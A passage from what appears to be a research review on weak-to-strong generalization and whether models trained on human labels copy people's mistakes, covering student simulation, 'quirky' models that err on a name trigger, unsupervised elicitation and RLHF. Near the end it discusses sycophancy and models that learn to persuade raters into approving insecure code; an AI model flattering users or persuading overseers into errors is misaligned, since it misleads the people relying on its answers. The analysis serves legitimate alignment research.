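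*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without being the stronger model. In the paper's main setting, supervisor and student are linear regressions with the same parameters, and both train by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the student learns only from the supervisor's predictions on new inputs. If there are fewer of these predictions than parameters, they do not fully determine the student. The student then retains only part of the supervisor's solution, and it outperforms the supervisor if the part it loses contains more error than useful signal. This can happen when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because the student tends to retain the directions with the most variation. If the inputs vary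 equally in all directions, the student does not improve on the supervisor.

The gain here comes from a shortage of labels, so it would disappear with unlimited labels. In one simulation with 400 parameters, the student did worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more. But with 400 or more labels, a student in this setting copies its supervisor exactly, so the gain is zero.

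The answer changes if the student's capacity limits how closely it can copy its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student that has more features than its supervisor but too few to reproduce it exactly. If the student has enough features to improve on its supervisor at all, it always does so when given enough labels, and even unlimited labels would not remove the gain. As with the misfit inequality, the gain lasts because the student cannot express all of the supervisor's errors. Once the student has enough features and enough labels, it becomes an exact copy here too.

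These models are linear, unlike real students. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite some evidence at a larger scale, from experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) on language models trained on other models' outputs. Beyond a certain point, training on more of those outputs pushed the gain towards zero, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

Limited training time can also prevent copying. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) considers an infinitely wide student that learns from the supervisor's predictions on every possible input, so neither labels nor capacity is scarce. The student learns some components of the supervisor's function much faster than others. If the target consists of fast components and the supervisor's errors lie mostly in slow ones, a student stopped at the right time learns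 the target and avoids most of the errors. At best, the student's error is on the order of the square of the supervisor's. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.01 on a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the student's could be around 0.0001. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with the same error as the supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette derive these results for a mathematical approximation that closely matched their simulations.

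This kind of gain persists even with unlimited labels if training stops early enough, but it depends on the student learning the truth before the errors. A model that could already predict human mistakes might learn both at the same speed, and then there would be no point in training at which it had learned the truth but not the errors.

The Alignment Forum essay that compares imitation to video game emulation suggests limiting the labels' influence instead. Each new label would count for less than the one before, so their total influence would stay bounded no matter how many labels there are. The essay does not work out how to measure that influence. The bound would also have to be low enough to prevent copying but high enough to let the student learn the task, and the range of bounds that do both would be narrower the more salient human judgments are to the student.

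## Whether language models can predict and copy human mistakes

The supervisors in the experiments so far were small models, artificial labels or mathematical functions. With human supervisors, the argument depends on whether a model can predict people's mistakes, whether a little fine-tuning brings out those predictions more easily than the correct answers, and whether models trained on human labels learn to copy the mistakes in practice. There is far more evidence on prediction than on training.

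Much of the evidence comes from research on simulated students, which developers use to test AI tutors. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. The pupil gets 63 for 182 − 125 instead of 57, and will probably make similar mistakes whenever a subtraction requires borrowing. Such mistakes are systematic in the sense of premise 3. But pupils also make mistakes because they guess or lose concentration, and it is less clear how much of the error in experts' judgments on hard tasks is systematic.

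### Playing a student and predicting one

Do and colleagues asked seven language models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, to play a student who had just given a wrong answer. A simulated teacher then gave one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception on a similar topic, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A student who really held the misconception should change the answer mainly after targeted feedback. The Selective Flip Score (SFS) measures this:

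SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

Each F is the share of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after targeted (T), misaligned (M) or generic (G) feedback. A model that always switched after targeted feedback and never after the other two kinds would score 1. A score near 0 means the content of the feedback made little difference. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, so its score was 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10. Across all models, datasets and prompts, scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. Models that could find the right answer without guidance had the lowest scores.

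A model that fails to stay in character may still be able to predict the student. Do and colleagues did not tell the models which misconception had caused the wrong answer. When asked to explain the answer before the teacher responded, several of the stronger models gave reasoning that fit the misconception well, but they abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected. The score also compares models with an ideal student, but a real student who is told that an answer is wrong may well find the right one.

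*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty the competence paradox and argues that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so its expertise still affects how it plays a novice. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The weakest third of students answered 22% of the questions correctly, but a large Qwen3.5 model playing those students answered 78% to 83% correctly, depending on the prompt.

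Jiang and colleagues then had the same model predict the student instead, with no further training. Their system describes the student in the third person, using past answers and a matching profile from a collection of invented students. It predicts how the student will approach the current question, including any step where the student will go wrong. Fixed rules turn that prediction into instructions, and the model writes an answer that follows them. For the weakest third of the Brazilian students, the system answered 15% of the questions correctly, much closer to the students' actual 22%.

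The prediction system also reproduced some specific errors. In one tutoring session, a learner expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. The prediction system made the same mistake, while all four role-playing methods gave the correct answer, 3n − 12. Across two collections of real tutoring dialogues, the system reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of learners' errors, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-playing method. Another language model judged whether errors matched, counting only those that involved the same type of knowledge, the same step and the same cause.

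The system was much worse at predicting exactly when a student would go wrong. On a set of third-grade mathematics questions, it agreed with the real student on 75% of results (right or wrong). The students were right 83% of the time, so always predicting a right answer would have been more accurate. On the other two sets of test questions, the system beat the best constant guess by only 2 or 3 percentage points. On the dialogues where it reproduced 56.5% of real errors, its scores imply that only about a quarter of the errors it produced matched the learner's.

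Student models tend not to copy random errors. The danger is that they will copy mistakes that many people share or that one person makes repeatedly, so a model's failure to predict individual slips matters less for imitation saliency.

Models' success at predicting human mistakes is also more relevant to fine-tuning than their failure at role-play. In role-play, a model has to act as if it did not know the answer. Fine-tuning on human labels only rewards the model for matching a person's answer, and knowing the right answer can help with that, because a model that can solve a problem can also work out where a person is likely to go wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe the model's competence as "the source of faithful errors". If so, a more capable model could be better at copying people, even though larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

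The ability to predict human mistakes may not be salient. When Jiang and colleagues removed the step that predicts how the student will approach the question, the system's average accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, compared with 39% for the real students. The model could predict the students' errors, but it did so only when the system made it reason explicitly about the student, a step that ordinary fine-tuning on labels doesn't include.

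### Models trained on people's answers

Training can give a model some of this ability to predict mistakes. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on records of chess players, people learning English and mathematics students. They first trained it on pooled records from 100 or 200 people, then trained a separate copy on the records of each person they wanted to simulate.

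On new chess positions, the copies chose the player's actual move about 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt. Maia2, a specialized model that is given only the position and the player's rating, chose it 45% of the time. Much of what is predictable about a player's moves is therefore common to players of similar strength. In mathematics, where students chose among four options, the copies matched the student's choice 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4. Both measures count good moves and correct answers as well as mistakes.

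Only the English task measured errors specifically, by comparing the number and types of mistakes in the model's essays with those in the learner's. The copies scored 0.56, a fairly small gain over the 0.51 scored by both GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen model.

Pretraining on human text could make human behavior more salient in later training. In chess, learning about players in general made each one easier to copy, and the copies got worse when Yang and colleagues replaced the pooled records with repeated records from a single player. Pretraining could have a similar effect on a much larger scale. The shared weights in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would likewise let a reporter reuse the predictor's model of people.

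A test of imitation saliency needs a model that can already do the task better than the people it learns from. Before training, the Qwen model in the chess experiment could not reliably predict even legal moves, so the results do not show a model copying people in place of a better answer it could have given.

Do and colleagues provide some evidence of that kind. After their role-play tests, they fine-tuned two of the smaller models on several thousand synthetic replies from a student who changes the answer only after relevant feedback. Qwen3-4B could usually find the right answer by itself, but after fine-tuning its SFS rose by 0.555 on arithmetic and by 0.250 on Eedi, a set of real multiple-choice questions with a finer classification of misconceptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.447 and 0.090. A modest amount of training can therefore teach a model to withhold an answer it could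 have given. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies to show ideal behavior, so the experiment did not measure how readily a model would pick up real people's mistakes.

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues made the broadest attempt to predict human choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of people's decisions in psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), the resulting model, also called Centaur, matched human behavior better than both its base model and existing cognitive models, including on tasks it wasn't trained on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well but questions what this implies about human cognition.

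The more important limitation for premise 1 is that these comparisons cover all of people's choices, not just their mistakes. If people choose well 80% of the time, a model that always predicts the good choice will be right 80% of the time and miss every mistake. Centaur is good evidence that fine-tuning on human decisions can teach a model regularities that carry over to new tasks, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict errors.

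### When a model holds both answers

To compare the salience of a correct answer and a person's wrong one, researchers need a model that has both. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a way to create one. On 12 datasets, "quirky" models learned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise, such as when it contained "Alice".

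After the models learned to repeat Bob's errors, linear probes could still usually find the correct answer in their middle layers, even when the output was wrong. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between Alice's prompts and Bob's in AUROC, a measure of how reliably a probe ranks true statements above false ones. On questions harder than those it had trained on, it recovered 75%.

This is encouraging, but the best probe was trained on correct labels, which developers would lack on tasks that people cannot judge. Probes trained without labels did much worse when their training examples mixed Alice's prompts with Bob's. Bob's errors also followed artificial rules, so they may be easier to separate from the truth than real human beliefs.

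Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more directly which feature determines the answers. Unsupervised elicitation aims to get correct answers from a model without any labels, usually by looking for answers that are consistent with one another. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added that a professor favored one of the two, which they picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense, within 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

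The prompt included the professor's opinion, as it included the supervisor's answer in Burns and colleagues' test, so the model did not have to predict either. Another of Canavan and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem. They asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods gave answers that tracked the statements' political leaning, left-wing or right-wing, more closely than their truth. These methods included a probe trained on labeled easy questions about which of two numbers is larger. Methods meant to find truth can evidently pick up a feature that the model infers for itself instead. However, political leaning is not a prediction of what a person would answer, and the experiments did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

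*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) reports a more favorable result with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that follow simple rules, such as not marking two different answers to a question as both true. The model then trains on those labels. ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. It performed at chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

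On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ICM reached 90.9% accuracy with Llama 3.1 70B, almost the same as training on correct labels (92.0%). If popular belief had been more salient than the truth, ICM should have labeled many of the misconceptions as true. This counts against the strongest version of premise 2, which holds that human belief is generally more salient to a model than the truth.

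But people have written a great deal about why common misconceptions are wrong, and a pretrained model has probably been trained on some of it. It may even have been trained on the test questions, since Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check Llama's training data. A mistake that nobody has noticed would have no published corrections to make the right answer stand out.

### Training on human labels

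Burns and colleagues proposed testing directly whether their results apply to human supervisors. Researchers would train a strong model on labels from people of limited skill, such as third graders, then see whether the model behaves as it does when trained on a small model's labels. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

In the closest experiment, Wen and colleagues chose a task at which models are much better than people. Five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right on 60% of 100 test pairs. A Llama model reached about 80% with correct labels and did almost as well with ICM. It was less accurate when the prompt contained 48 examples with the annotators' labels.

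Poor labels thus kept the model from using what it knew, but this may have little to do with copying. Only 53.8% of the 48 labels were correct, barely better than a coin toss, so they gave the model almost no information about the task. Detecting copying would require checking whether the model repeated the annotators' particular mistakes. The model saw the labels as examples in its prompt and was not trained on them.

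In another experiment, Wen and colleagues did fine-tune a model on human labels, to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers. Training on crowd workers' choices gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ICM. The test used the majority vote of four people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The lower score could reflect workers' individual errors, but the test can't detect the shared mistakes that matter most for imitation saliency.

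Training on labels from GPT-4o gave a similar 65.2%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its own judgment on this task. That would be an example of human supervision holding back a capable model, but two similar scores are weak evidence for it.

Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model trained on production-quality human labels and the other with a reward model trained on ICM's labels. The two did equally well on average, but the assistant trained with human labels was better at mathematics and code, while the other was better at chat and safety. They suspect that the human labels were more accurate for mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may have shared some of the human raters' mistakes.

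### Copying a belief and persuading a rater

Raters' mistakes can also affect a model without the model copying their beliefs. If a reviewer wrongly thinks an encryption routine is secure, a model that copies the reviewer will call it secure when asked. A model that has learned to persuade might write an insecure program and defend it so confidently that a reviewer with no prior opinion approves it. Unlike copying, persuasion can lead people into mistakes they would not otherwise have made. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking raters for their own answers before showing them the model's.

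In RLHF, the reward model can copy raters' false beliefs, and the main model can learn to sound confident or flattering if raters like that. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model often repeats a belief the user stated in the prompt, and it may do so because agreement earns a higher rating, though this can look like copying a human error.

Canavan and colleagues cite work by Wen, Zhong and others (2025) in which RLHF made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. This is a serious problem for human feedback, but it offers little support for premise 2. A persuasive model has to anticipate how a person will react to its answer, which is different from finding it easy to give the answer the person would have given.

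Models are already better than most potential supervisors at mathematics, where machine-checked proofs provide a training signal that does not depend on human judgment. As Wen and colleagues note, most tasks have no comparable check, and imitation saliency is mainly a concern for those tasks.
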